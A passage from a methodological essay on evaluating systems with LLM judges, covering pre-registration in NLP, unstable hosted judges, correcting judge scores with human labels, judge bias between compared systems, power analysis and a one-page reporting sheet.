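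A log's trustworthiness also depends on whether its dates can be trusted. Sunkavalli discloses that the record of when the plan became final is kept in version control that the author runs, and that the OSF copy dates from 28 August 2026, after data collection.

Readers have to take less on trust when a paper also reports the result under the original plan. Chacón Sartori and García did this when they changed their test, but not when they doubled their sample from the registered 100 questions per field. Without separate results for the registered sample, readers can't tell how much the conclusions depend on the increase.

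## Obstacles to pre-registration in NLP benchmarking

Few papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind most judged benchmarks, have a registered plan, which a deviation log requires. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for "preregister" and "preregistration" and found four papers that mentioned the practice, two of them from their own group. Only two of the four shared a registration.

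NLP researchers had already taken up other reforms, such as preprints, reproducibility checklists and tutorials on statistics. van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed adding registration on a public site such as OSF, and drafted a separate form for each kind of paper:

| Kind of paper | Examples of what researchers would state in advance |
|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | Hypotheses, parameter settings, data splits, and how well they already know the data set |
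| Reproduction | What counts as success, and the margin of error |
| New data set | Its purpose, how they will sample, and when they will stop collecting |
| Survey | Search terms, and criteria for including papers |
| Position paper | Nothing, since there is no study to plan |

Draft pre-registration forms also exist for parts of a study, such as an error analysis or an evaluation by human readers. The forms predate LLM judges, but a team could easily adapt them. The human-evaluation form has questions about what kind of evaluators will take part and what they will see. For a judged benchmark, the answers would be the judge's version and the prompt. The reproduction form also covers the definition of success for the second judge, which the May 2026 standard leaves out.

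### The objections of 2023

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one in favour of preregistration and one sceptical of it. The paper assumes that reviewers would assess each plan before the study, as in a registered report, so several of its objections are weaker against the May 2026 standard, which requires only a time-stamped plan.

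A sceptic's most practical objection to pre-registration is about timing. Clinical researchers register a trial before they assign the first patient to a treatment, but NLP has no equivalent moment because test sets are public and teams reuse them for years. If registration had to come before the data, each data set could support only one registered study. A defender replies that this would push people to build new test sets, which would be healthy for a field that tunes its methods to old ones.

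van Miltenburg and colleagues had a less drastic answer. They separate the test set from the systems' outputs and the evaluation scores, and consider it fine to register when only the test set exists. Researchers should also disclose how well they know it.

A benchmark scored by an LLM judge can be pre-registered as late as just before the judge's first verdict. Han and Kim's November 2026 study shows that this can work with existing data. The researchers used the human votes already collected for Chatbot Arena battles to choose which pairs of systems their main precision analysis would cover. They then froze the prompt, sample, hypotheses and code before requesting any verdicts for the main sample.

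They still departed from the plan by dropping one of six registered judges after seeing results from three of the others. They say they hadn't opened another hosting account. One registered hypothesis was that the judges' rankings of nine systems would have a median correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking. The median for the remaining five judges was 0.67. Based on the published figures, a sixth judge could have raised it to 0.78 at most, so the hypothesis would have failed even with that judge included. Readers can check this only because the plan and the change are on record.

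Sceptics also object that much good NLP research is exploratory. In 2019, Pires and colleagues found that multilingual BERT, an early language model, could transfer what it learned in one language to another, even across different scripts, and did so best between structurally similar languages. It's hard to see how they could have listed those findings beforehand. Defenders answer that exploratory work needn't be registered. Sceptics worry that registration would still bring prestige, so supervisors would steer students towards safe, predictable hypotheses.

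That is a real risk for the field as a whole, but it matters less for a paper whose main result is that system A beats system B with a small p-value. Such a paper makes a confirmatory claim, however it is labelled. Søgaard and colleagues add a sensible condition, that researchers must be free to relabel a registered study as exploratory. If a researcher predicts that one technique will win and a rival wins on all three data sets, publishing that result as exploratory is much better than hunting for three other data sets that support the prediction.

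A third objection is that negative results, which registration is supposed to make easier to publish, may be scarce in NLP because they are hard to establish, not because reviewers are biased against them. One convincing success is enough to show that a technique can help, but showing that it doesn't help takes failures across many models, data sets and implementations. The defender accepts this and claims only that reviewers who approve a plan in advance can't mark the paper down for its result.

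Claims from judged benchmarks are narrower, so a negative result must be precise but doesn't have to cover every possible setting. With 10 clusters and the 12-point spread that Chacón Sartori and García report, a measured win rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59%. That interval includes GADMEC's 57.4% win rate against Greedy, so the result couldn't rule out a lead that large. Registering the test case would have protected a null result from selective reporting, but the result wouldn't have shown that the two selectors were equally good.

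Researchers may also fear being scooped, since a larger laboratory could read a public plan and finish the experiment first. If registering a plan gave its owners a claim to the idea, people might rush to register ideas they never test and discourage others from trying them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that plans can stay private. OSF allows a four-year embargo, and AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely. Søgaard and colleagues respond that private plans can't stop two groups from duplicating each other's work. That is true, but the May 2026 standard uses registration only to separate planned tests from later ones, and a private plan does that if the team publishes it with the paper.

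The sceptic suggests that registration could increase p-hacking, because people will want to defend predictions they have made in public. The registered judge studies of 2026 show little sign of this. Han and Kim reported that their ranking hypothesis failed, and Sunkavalli's essay-judge audit reported two failed predictions in its abstract. But these are a few studies by people who chose to register, so they can't show what would happen if conferences required registration.

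The last objection is that NLP moves fast enough for researchers to correct mistakes without pre-registration. Code and data are usually open, so others can repeat a study within weeks, and Søgaard and colleagues conclude that this makes registration less urgent. The defender of registration in their paper replies that few groups can afford to retrain a large model. Judging costs far less than training, but a rerun with the published prompt repeats whatever choices produced the original result, and it is possible only if the judge is still available.

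### Where a false positive would be costly

As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only when a paper is confirmatory and a false positive in its area could do serious harm. Their main examples of such areas are legal and medical decision support. Reviewers could reject an unregistered paper that met both conditions, unless its authors labelled it exploratory. Ethics reviewers, who already flag papers with unusual risks, would decide borderline cases.

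By this test, the May 2026 comparison would be exempt, because if GADMEC is really no better than Greedy, the people who adopt it waste some computation. The requirement would apply to a benchmark that claims a medical chatbot gives safer advice than its predecessor, or that a new safeguard reduces harmful answers, because somebody might deploy the system based on the result.

The plan for a safety evaluation should also treat wrongly declaring a model safe as the false positive. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model gives more harmful answers than the old one, finds no significant difference, and treats the new model as safe. The dangerous mistake is then to miss a real increase, and a stricter significance threshold makes that more likely. The plan could instead require a non-inferiority test, in which the data must rule out an increase in harmful answers of more than, for example,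 one percentage point. Registration is especially useful here because a developer who picks the acceptable increase after seeing the results can always pick one that the model passes.

The compromise is a reasonable rule for when reviewers should reject a paper, but it is less convincing as a guide to when registration is useful, because a p-value depends on how many tests the team planned even if the research could not harm anyone. A low-risk paper with a corrected threshold should at least state that it had no registered plan.

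### Hosted judges and thresholds

Most teams access their judge through a provider's servers, so they are pre-registering a judge they don't control. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a model could predict from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. They first required the model's readings to meet stability thresholds fixed in advance. The model failed in both reported campaigns, so they never got to test its predictions.

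In one campaign, the model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. When the researchers repeated the measurements, the median correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.400, below the required 0.90. In the other, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. The researchers resent 100 byte-identical requests the next day, and the judge returned the same full ranking for 78 of them, while the plan required 99%. None of the recorded information about the model had changed.

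Zhu and Zhang registered a follow-up to check whether the provider had altered the model overnight. They sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight made no visible difference. Across models from four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

Batching probably contributes to the instability. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic inside the model. On a server that the researchers controlled, with software meant to prevent this, agreement among well-formed rankings was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. Zhu and Zhang note that this doesn't prove batching causes the instability on commercial services.

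The thresholds were also badly chosen. In the first campaign, the four solutions were all right or all wrong in about 84% of tasks, so there was often nothing meaningful to rank. In the second, a single swap in a list of ten counted as a failure, yet on the same 100 requests the judge kept the same top choice 95% of the time and the same order for 98.6% of pairs. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that neither threshold was reachable.

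Registration did stop them from switching to the flattering 98.6% afterwards. But it also held them to a test that probably no hosted judge of this kind could have passed. Their advice is to measure the judge's noise in a pilot, simulate how often a good and a bad judge would pass, and only then register the threshold. (They also disclose that they froze one stage of the second campaign after seeing two development results.)

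Noise in the verdicts should affect pairwise benchmarks less, because each verdict involves one choice and random reversals favour neither system. Han and Kim judged 500 battles three times in both orders. The share of battles with the same outcome each time ranged from 81% for GPT-6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A registered plan can tolerate that much noise if its criterion is based on the win rate rather than on every verdict repeating exactly.

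Pre-registration is difficult when the judge named in the plan may become unavailable. The provider withdrew one of Sunkavalli's judges partway through the audit, and Zhu and Zhang note that another provider retired its undated model names in mid-2026. Even ordinary settings may be unavailable, since one service they tried rejected a temperature of 0. According to *Frontier Lag*, developers release new models every few weeks or months, while papers take about a year. If reviewers take several months to approve a registered report, the named judge may be gone by then. Naming a fallback judge in the plan partly solves this problem. An open model that the team can store and run itself is a better solution, if it judges well enough.

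### Leaderboards

Leaderboards are hard to pre-register because they rank every entry by a single score without testing a particular hypothesis. A board with 28 models, like the one in Yorke's study, contains 378 pairs. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the significance threshold at about 0.00013, and few differences between adjacent models would be significant at that level.

Developers also have an incentive to rerun a benchmark and report the best result. A developer who could choose among Yorke's three identical runs would publish the one that ranked its model 7th instead of 11th. Pre-registering a single run would remove that choice.

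A leaderboard's operator is better placed than its entrants to commit to an evaluation plan in advance. The operator could publish the judge, prompt and scoring rule before releasing the questions, and allow each system one scored entry per release. Developers who want to make a statistical claim could then register the one or two comparisons they care about. A single ranking would still be useful for browsing, but readers would not have to treat every difference in scores as a tested result.

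### What conferences and journals ask for

ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main NLP conferences, has authors complete a checklist when they submit. They state whether they reported error bars, and whether each result comes from a single run, an average or the best of several. Under the guidance, they should also report their searches for good settings, even those that didn't lead to their best result, which comes fairly close to a pilot history. But the checklist has no question about hypotheses, registration or deviations, and a justified "no" to any question isn't grounds for rejection.

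One suggestion in the guidance conflicts with the proposed standard. For error bars, the guidance mentions Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution and so treat every question as independent. An author who follows this advice on a heavily clustered benchmark could report error bars that are far too narrow.

Starting with EMNLP 2025, conferences publish completed Responsible NLP checklists as appendices to papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). If the checklist included a question such as "Did you register your main comparisons, and where?", it would take a minute to answer, and every reader could see the answer. The question would be useful even if registration were not a condition of acceptance.

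Registered reports would require a much larger change. ACL Rolling Review welcomes negative results but accepts only "completed" work, according to its call for papers, so a team can't submit a plan. Reviewers are also scarce. Since October 2026, it has capped submissions, and it guarantees a review only if a qualified person agrees to do reviewing work in return. Each such person can support at most two submissions. Reviewing plans as well would draw on the same people. However, Søgaard and colleagues thought ACL Rolling Review could make it easier for the same reviewers to follow a study from plan to paper.

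A time-stamped plan takes no reviewer time, but the team must finish it before judging starts. Judging comes near the end of a project, when the team may have only days left before the deadline. Authors must also remove their names from any linked material to preserve anonymity, which is a small complication. The submission rules do offer some protection against being scooped, because authors don't have to make detailed comparisons with work that appeared less than three months before the deadline.

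Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues, including the large conferences NeurIPS and ICML, don't require registration. ICML has since published Vaccaro's position paper arguing for registering experiments on LLMs, but publishing it doesn't make registration a requirement. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journals that offered registered reports, though some may have started since then.

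Researchers have tried to encourage pre-registration through workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. In 2023, Søgaard and colleagues could see no publications or change in practice from the 2019 and 2021 events, although the 2021 organisers had promised papers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the NeurIPS workshops as small, with few submissions compared with the main conference. The workshops' limited effect suggests that a voluntary side event won't change much while the main conference doesn't require pre-registration. None of the three was an NLP event, though, so this isn't strong evidence about how NLP researchers would respond.

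### Who registers, and where

Nobody seems to have counted how many judge studies registered a plan in 2026. At least five did:

| Study | Where the researchers kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Chacón Sartori and García, May | Dated documents in their own release archive |
| Sunkavalli, August | The author's version control, with a copy on OSF after data collection |
| Zhu and Zhang, September | Commits in the project's own repository |
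| Han and Kim, October | A version-control tag, and explicitly no outside registry |
| Han and Kim, November | Hashed files, released with the preprint |

Five is more than the two registrations that van Miltenburg and colleagues found in the whole Anthology, but the figures aren't comparable. The five are preprints about judging itself, by people with a particular interest in measurement. Papers that use a judge only to show that a new system is better probably register much less often. Chacón Sartori and García call the practice rare in NLP, and Zhu and Zhang say few researchers have done it.

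None of the five describes submitting its plan to an outside registry before the data came in. The likely reason is convenience, since the code is already under version control and adding a tag takes seconds. Version control also keeps every later edit, which helps with a deviation log. But readers have to trust the team's dates. Uploading the same file to OSF or AsPredicted would fix this in a few minutes. *Frontier Lag*, which audits published evaluations of AI, did register with OSF.

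Norman and colleagues wrote down seven predictions on 14 April 2026, after five phases of their study and before they tested the newest models. They decline to call this formal pre-registration because they kept the record private. They fully confirmed three predictions, refuted one, and found partial or limited support for the other three. These results are useful to readers who trust the researchers, who make clear by declining the term that such trust is required.

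### What registration costs

van Miltenburg and colleagues say that registration adds little work in their experience, since researchers have to think through the same decisions anyway. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers associated it with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it. Neither source gives hours for a judged benchmark.

Writing a pre-registration plan can cost more than running the experiment. Chacón Sartori and García spent about $95 on verdicts from their main judge, whereas a plan that took one person an eight-hour day at $50 an hour would cost $400. Zhu and Zhang spent even less, making roughly 62,000 requests for under 70 yuan, or about $10. This difference makes registration look out of proportion and makes it more tempting to run the study without registering it.

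The time spent on a plan should, however, be compared with the work of the whole project rather than with the cost of judging alone. The May 2026 team also had to collect the papers, generate and check the questions, build the selectors and write the article, and a day spent on the plan is small compared with that. The next plan would be quicker to write because most of the fields would stay the same.

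Cheap judging also offers a way around several of the objections. Van Miltenburg and colleagues relay a suggestion from the statisticians Gelman and Loken to explore existing data freely, then confirm any positive finding in a registered replication on new data. The $95 covered around 4,000 verdicts, so judging the four main comparisons again on 200 new questions per field would cost about $20. Most of the effort would go into writing those questions, preferably for new combinations of subfields. The registered plan could be short because the exploratory work would already have settled the prompt, the clusters and the test.

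## What else a minimum standard might need

Calling a standard "minimum" implies that every part of it is necessary and that the parts together are enough. Whether that is true depends on what a paper claims. In the test case, a paper could make any of these claims about GADMEC and Greedy:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 preferred GADMEC's answers on these questions | A count of the verdicts |
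| It would also prefer them on new questions of the same kind | A cluster-aware test and a registered plan |
| The reason is GADMEC's choice of evidence | Fixed budgets |
| Other LLM judges would agree | A second judge |
| GADMEC's answers are better | Evidence that the judges are right |

Each of the four components is necessary for at least one of these claims, but none is necessary for all of them. None provides the evidence needed for the last claim, which is probably the one most readers care about. A team could follow the whole standard and still show only that two language models give higher scores to longer answers.

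### Correcting a score with human labels

The obvious way to find out how often an LLM judge is wrong is to have people judge a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to correct the judge's score, adapting a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

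In the simplest version, the judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The formula uses three numbers:

- *p* is the share of all answers that the judge marks correct.
- *q*₁, the judge's sensitivity, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct.
- *q*₀, its specificity, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect.

Write θ for the true share of correct answers, with people's labels taken as the truth. The judge's "correct" verdicts include the correct answers it recognises and the incorrect ones it lets through:

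*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If *p* = 0.70, *q*₀ = 0.80 and *q*₁ = 0.90, then θ = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.714, so the judge's score is 1.4 points too low. The same judge would score a weak system far too high. A score of 30% would correspond to a true score of 14.3%, because the judge passes a fifth of the wrong answers.

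Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also works for win rates. *q*₁ is then how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and *q*₀ is how often it picks B when people prefer B. If both are 85% in the test case, GADMEC's 57.4% win rate against Greedy becomes 60.6%, because balanced errors had pulled it towards 50%.

Suppose the judge is right on 90% of the questions where people prefer GADMEC but only 75% of those where they prefer Greedy, perhaps because it favors longer answers. The corrected win rate is then 49.8%, so two equally good systems would produce almost exactly the published result. Equal budgets, a registered plan and a cluster-aware test would not reveal the problem, and a second judge with the same bias would reproduce the false lead.

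### How many labels the correction takes

Correcting the score makes it noisier because the formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge. The error rates are also estimates, which adds more noise. In the example where the corrected score is 71.4%, its standard error would be 5.8 points, compared with 3.2 for the raw score, if there were 200 verdicts and the error rates were estimated from human labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

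Lee and colleagues give an example in which, with unlimited judge verdicts, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy works out to zero and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With the same judge and a corrected accuracy of 67%, their formula implies that about 540 labels are needed.

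A team with 200 human labels may not need the correction. If people judge 200 pairs, the win rate from those labels alone has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the team instead uses 200 labels to correct an LLM judge that is right 85% of the time, the standard error is 6.2 points with 200 LLM verdicts and 3.7 with an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues report on a conference poster that none of the judges they evaluated was yet accurate enough for the corrected score to clearly beat human labels alone, although the stronger judges came closer.

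A newer method, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), avoids some of this loss. It starts from the average of the human labels, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's average on the full set and on the labelled part. The adjustment is smaller when the judge tracks the human labels less closely, and if the judge doesn't track them at all, the method returns the human average.

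### When the judge is less accurate on one system

Comparisons are especially sensitive to a judge that is more accurate on one system than on the other. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an invented but realistic example in which a company updates a product that uses a language model. The update really does improve the answers, but the judge is three points less likely to recognise a correct answer in the new style:

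| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 90% | 87% |
| Incorrect answers the judge accepts | 5% | 5% |
| Judge's score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points shows up as a measured loss of 0.25 points. Adding questions only makes the wrong result more precise. If the company knew only that the judge's error rates on the two versions differed by at most three points, the true change could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

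Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model, is one documented cause of such differences. A company could easily encounter this bias if it switched its product to or from the judge's own model.

Fiedler found a much larger reversal in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could check the results. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the estimates were:

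| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and their 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the models excluded zero. Because the judges agreed, using a second one would not have helped. Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to both models made the result worse. Measuring them separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated its lead.

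Biology was an extreme case because the judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, a milder case, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, but the raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

People therefore need to label answers from both systems, and how many they need to label depends on the size of the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting Schultzberg's three-point difference in sensitivity, a team would need about 1,800 correct answers from each system. Few teams can collect that many labels, so they shouldn't draw firm conclusions from a two-point gain. In the test case, however, about 200 labelled pairs would be enough to reveal a judge that was right 90% of the time for one system and 75% for the other, if people preferred each system in half of the pairs. When such checks reveal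 a problem, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever correction gives the most favourable answer.

### What other proposals require

Several other groups have proposed tests or checklists for LLM judges. Norman and colleagues recommend a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* uses null tests, which check whether a judge prefers one of two identical answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests whether a judge can replace a human rater. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, ends with a checklist. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer one.

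| Proposal | What it requires | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Kappa, both answer orders, at least three runs, two kinds of benchmark, and a check that a consistent judge isn't biased by position | 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments |
| *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* | Ties on identical answers, and the right choice on pairs with a known better answer | 102 matched tasks in the main study, and several smaller or later ones |
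| Calderon and colleagues | Labels from at least three people on 50 to 100 examples | Ten datasets and six models |
| *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* | Human checks and confidence estimates in every language, and more than one judge | A survey of 33 papers |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Answers to 45 questions, from the purpose of the evaluation to its cost | A literature review |

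The alternative annotator test addresses the missing human check most directly. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the rest. The judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. The judge passes if it significantly beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests. The best models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o, passed on eight of the ten datasets.

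The test is a sensible way to decide whether a judge is about as good as another rater, and it allows for disagreement between people. On the MT-Bench comparisons in the study, three experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. But a judge can match a typical person overall and still favour one of the two systems in a benchmark. To detect that, the test would need to treat each system's wins separately.

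The best-supported part of Norman and colleagues' protocol is its warning that a consistent judge may still be a poor one. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was consistent but had a strong position bias. The requirement to use two kinds of benchmark is also well supported. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong.

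The evidence for reporting kappa is less convincing. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench to chance agreement of about one third. But with that much chance agreement, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. Kappa is still worth reporting, but only if it covers the same pairs as the raw agreement.

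Null tests are easy to run, but a judge that calls everything a tie would pass them. In the main study of *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, two judges compared identical answers under neutral and strict instructions, and in each of the four combinations they declared a winner in 0 of 102 cases. But under the strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time. The strict wording probably made it call more ties, as it did in an earlier experiment with the same model. The paper therefore requires a judge to pass both null tests and tests with different answers.

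The paper also shows that the result of a null test can depend on the text being compared. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of blank answers. For a benchmark, a more realistic null test is to run one system twice and compare the two sets of answers, as Zeng and colleagues did with LightRAG.

The checklists have the least evidence behind them, because nobody has shown that teams who fill them in reach more accurate conclusions. They are still useful for finding omissions. In the multilingual survey, 23 of the 33 papers had checked their judge against human or reference labels, but one of these built a judge for dialogue in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen of the 33 used judges from a single model family. The survey's checklist has no items on answer order, clusters or pre-registration.

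Chehbouni and colleagues ask teams which judges and prompts they tried and whether they reported the results, which would cover much of a pilot history. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) is the proposal closest to the four components. It calls for clustered uncertainty, balanced answer order, a final test on data the team didn't use for tuning, and simple controls, such as predicting the judge's scores from the words alone. In the test case, a rule that always picks the longer answer would be a good control. If that rule gave GADMEC a similar win rate, readers would have reason to doubt that the judge was rewarding better evidence.

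### Answer order, repeated calls and sample size

Any minimum standard should include random answer order, since it requires no extra judge calls. Judging every pair in both orders is harder to justify as a requirement. In the earlier example, the judge decides 20% of pairs by position and prefers A in 60% of the rest. With 200 questions in random order, A's expected lead is 8 points, or 2.3 standard errors. Judging both orders and dropping the pairs that conflict raises the lead to 2.6 standard errors. Using the same 400 calls to judge 400 different questions once each raises it to 3.2.

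New questions are therefore the better use of judge calls if the team can write them easily. When the questions are fixed, as in an existing benchmark, judging both orders is a reasonable way to get a little more information from them. A team that only wants to measure the position effect can swap the order on a sample of questions.

Repeated calls have a similar limitation because they add no new questions. Repeating 50 to 100 verdicts is enough to roughly measure the judge's noise.

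Researchers can estimate how many questions they need with a power analysis, which calculates the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. For a win rate, the number of decided comparisons is roughly

*n* = design effect × (*z*_α + *z*_β)² / [4(*w* − 0.5)²].

Here *w* is the smallest true win rate the team wants to detect. For a one-sided threshold of 0.0125, *z*_α is 2.24, and for an 80% chance of detection, *z*_β is 0.84. With a design effect of about 1.2, which reflects the mild clustering in the test case, detecting a 58% win rate takes about 445 decided comparisons and detecting 55% takes about 1,140. If the judge calls many ties, the team needs proportionally more questions.

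Chacón Sartori and García had at most 200 decided comparisons per test, in only 10 clusters. If GADMEC's true win rate was 58% and the clusters varied by 12 points, each test had about a one-in-three chance of passing the strict threshold. Four such tests would produce 1.3 significant results on average, so "one out of four" is about what one should expect even if all four leads were real.

Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. With 10 clusters and that much variation, a lead has to be about 10 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true lead of 8. The study would have needed about 24 clusters of 20 questions in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% win rate.

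### A one-page reporting sheet

A short sheet is more likely to be used than a list of 45 questions, especially if journals ask for it. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), many journals already require reporting guidelines, and researchers can also use them to design a study. One example is TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in medicine.

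The sheet below starts with the claim because the claim determines which other items are needed. NIST's distinction between a benchmark's own questions and similar questions in general supports starting there.

The costs are rough estimates for the four main comparisons in the test case, with about 800 verdicts at 2.4 cents each. They assume that staff time costs $50 an hour and that a person takes three minutes to judge a pair. Specialist material would take longer.

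| Item | Status | Reason | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the questions it covers | Required | Determines which other items apply | None |
| Judge version, full prompt and rule for ties | Required | Each can change the win rate | Minutes |
| Random answer order | Required | Stops position from favouring one system on average | None |
| Answers and verdicts for every question, with cluster labels | Required | Lets readers redo the analysis | An hour |
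| Human verdicts on answers from both systems | Conditional: the paper says one system is better | Tests whether the judge is right | $1,500 for three people and 200 pairs |
| Correction for judge error | Conditional: people labelled only part of the data | Uses the labels to adjust the full result | Minutes, once the labels exist |
| Fixed budgets, with actual use | Conditional: the paper credits a particular method | Rules out extra text or computation as the cause | Little, if planned from the start |
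| Cluster-aware test | Conditional: the claim extends to new passages, sources or topics | Avoids counting related questions as independent | Minutes |
| Registered plan and deviation log | Conditional: the paper presents a result as confirmatory | Shows which tests came before the results | Up to a day, or $400 |
| Second judge | Conditional: the claim goes beyond one named judge | Reveals preferences peculiar to one model | $20 |
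| Power analysis | Conditional: the paper interprets a non-significant result | Shows whether the study could have found a real difference | Minutes |
| Both answer orders for every pair | Optional | Reduces noise from position | $20 |
| Null test on 60 identical pairs | Optional, if the judge may call ties | Catches a judge that invents differences | $1.50 |
| Two repeat verdicts on 100 pairs | Optional | Measures the judge's noise | $5 |
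| Win rate under a "longer answer wins" rule | Optional | Shows whether length could explain the result | None |
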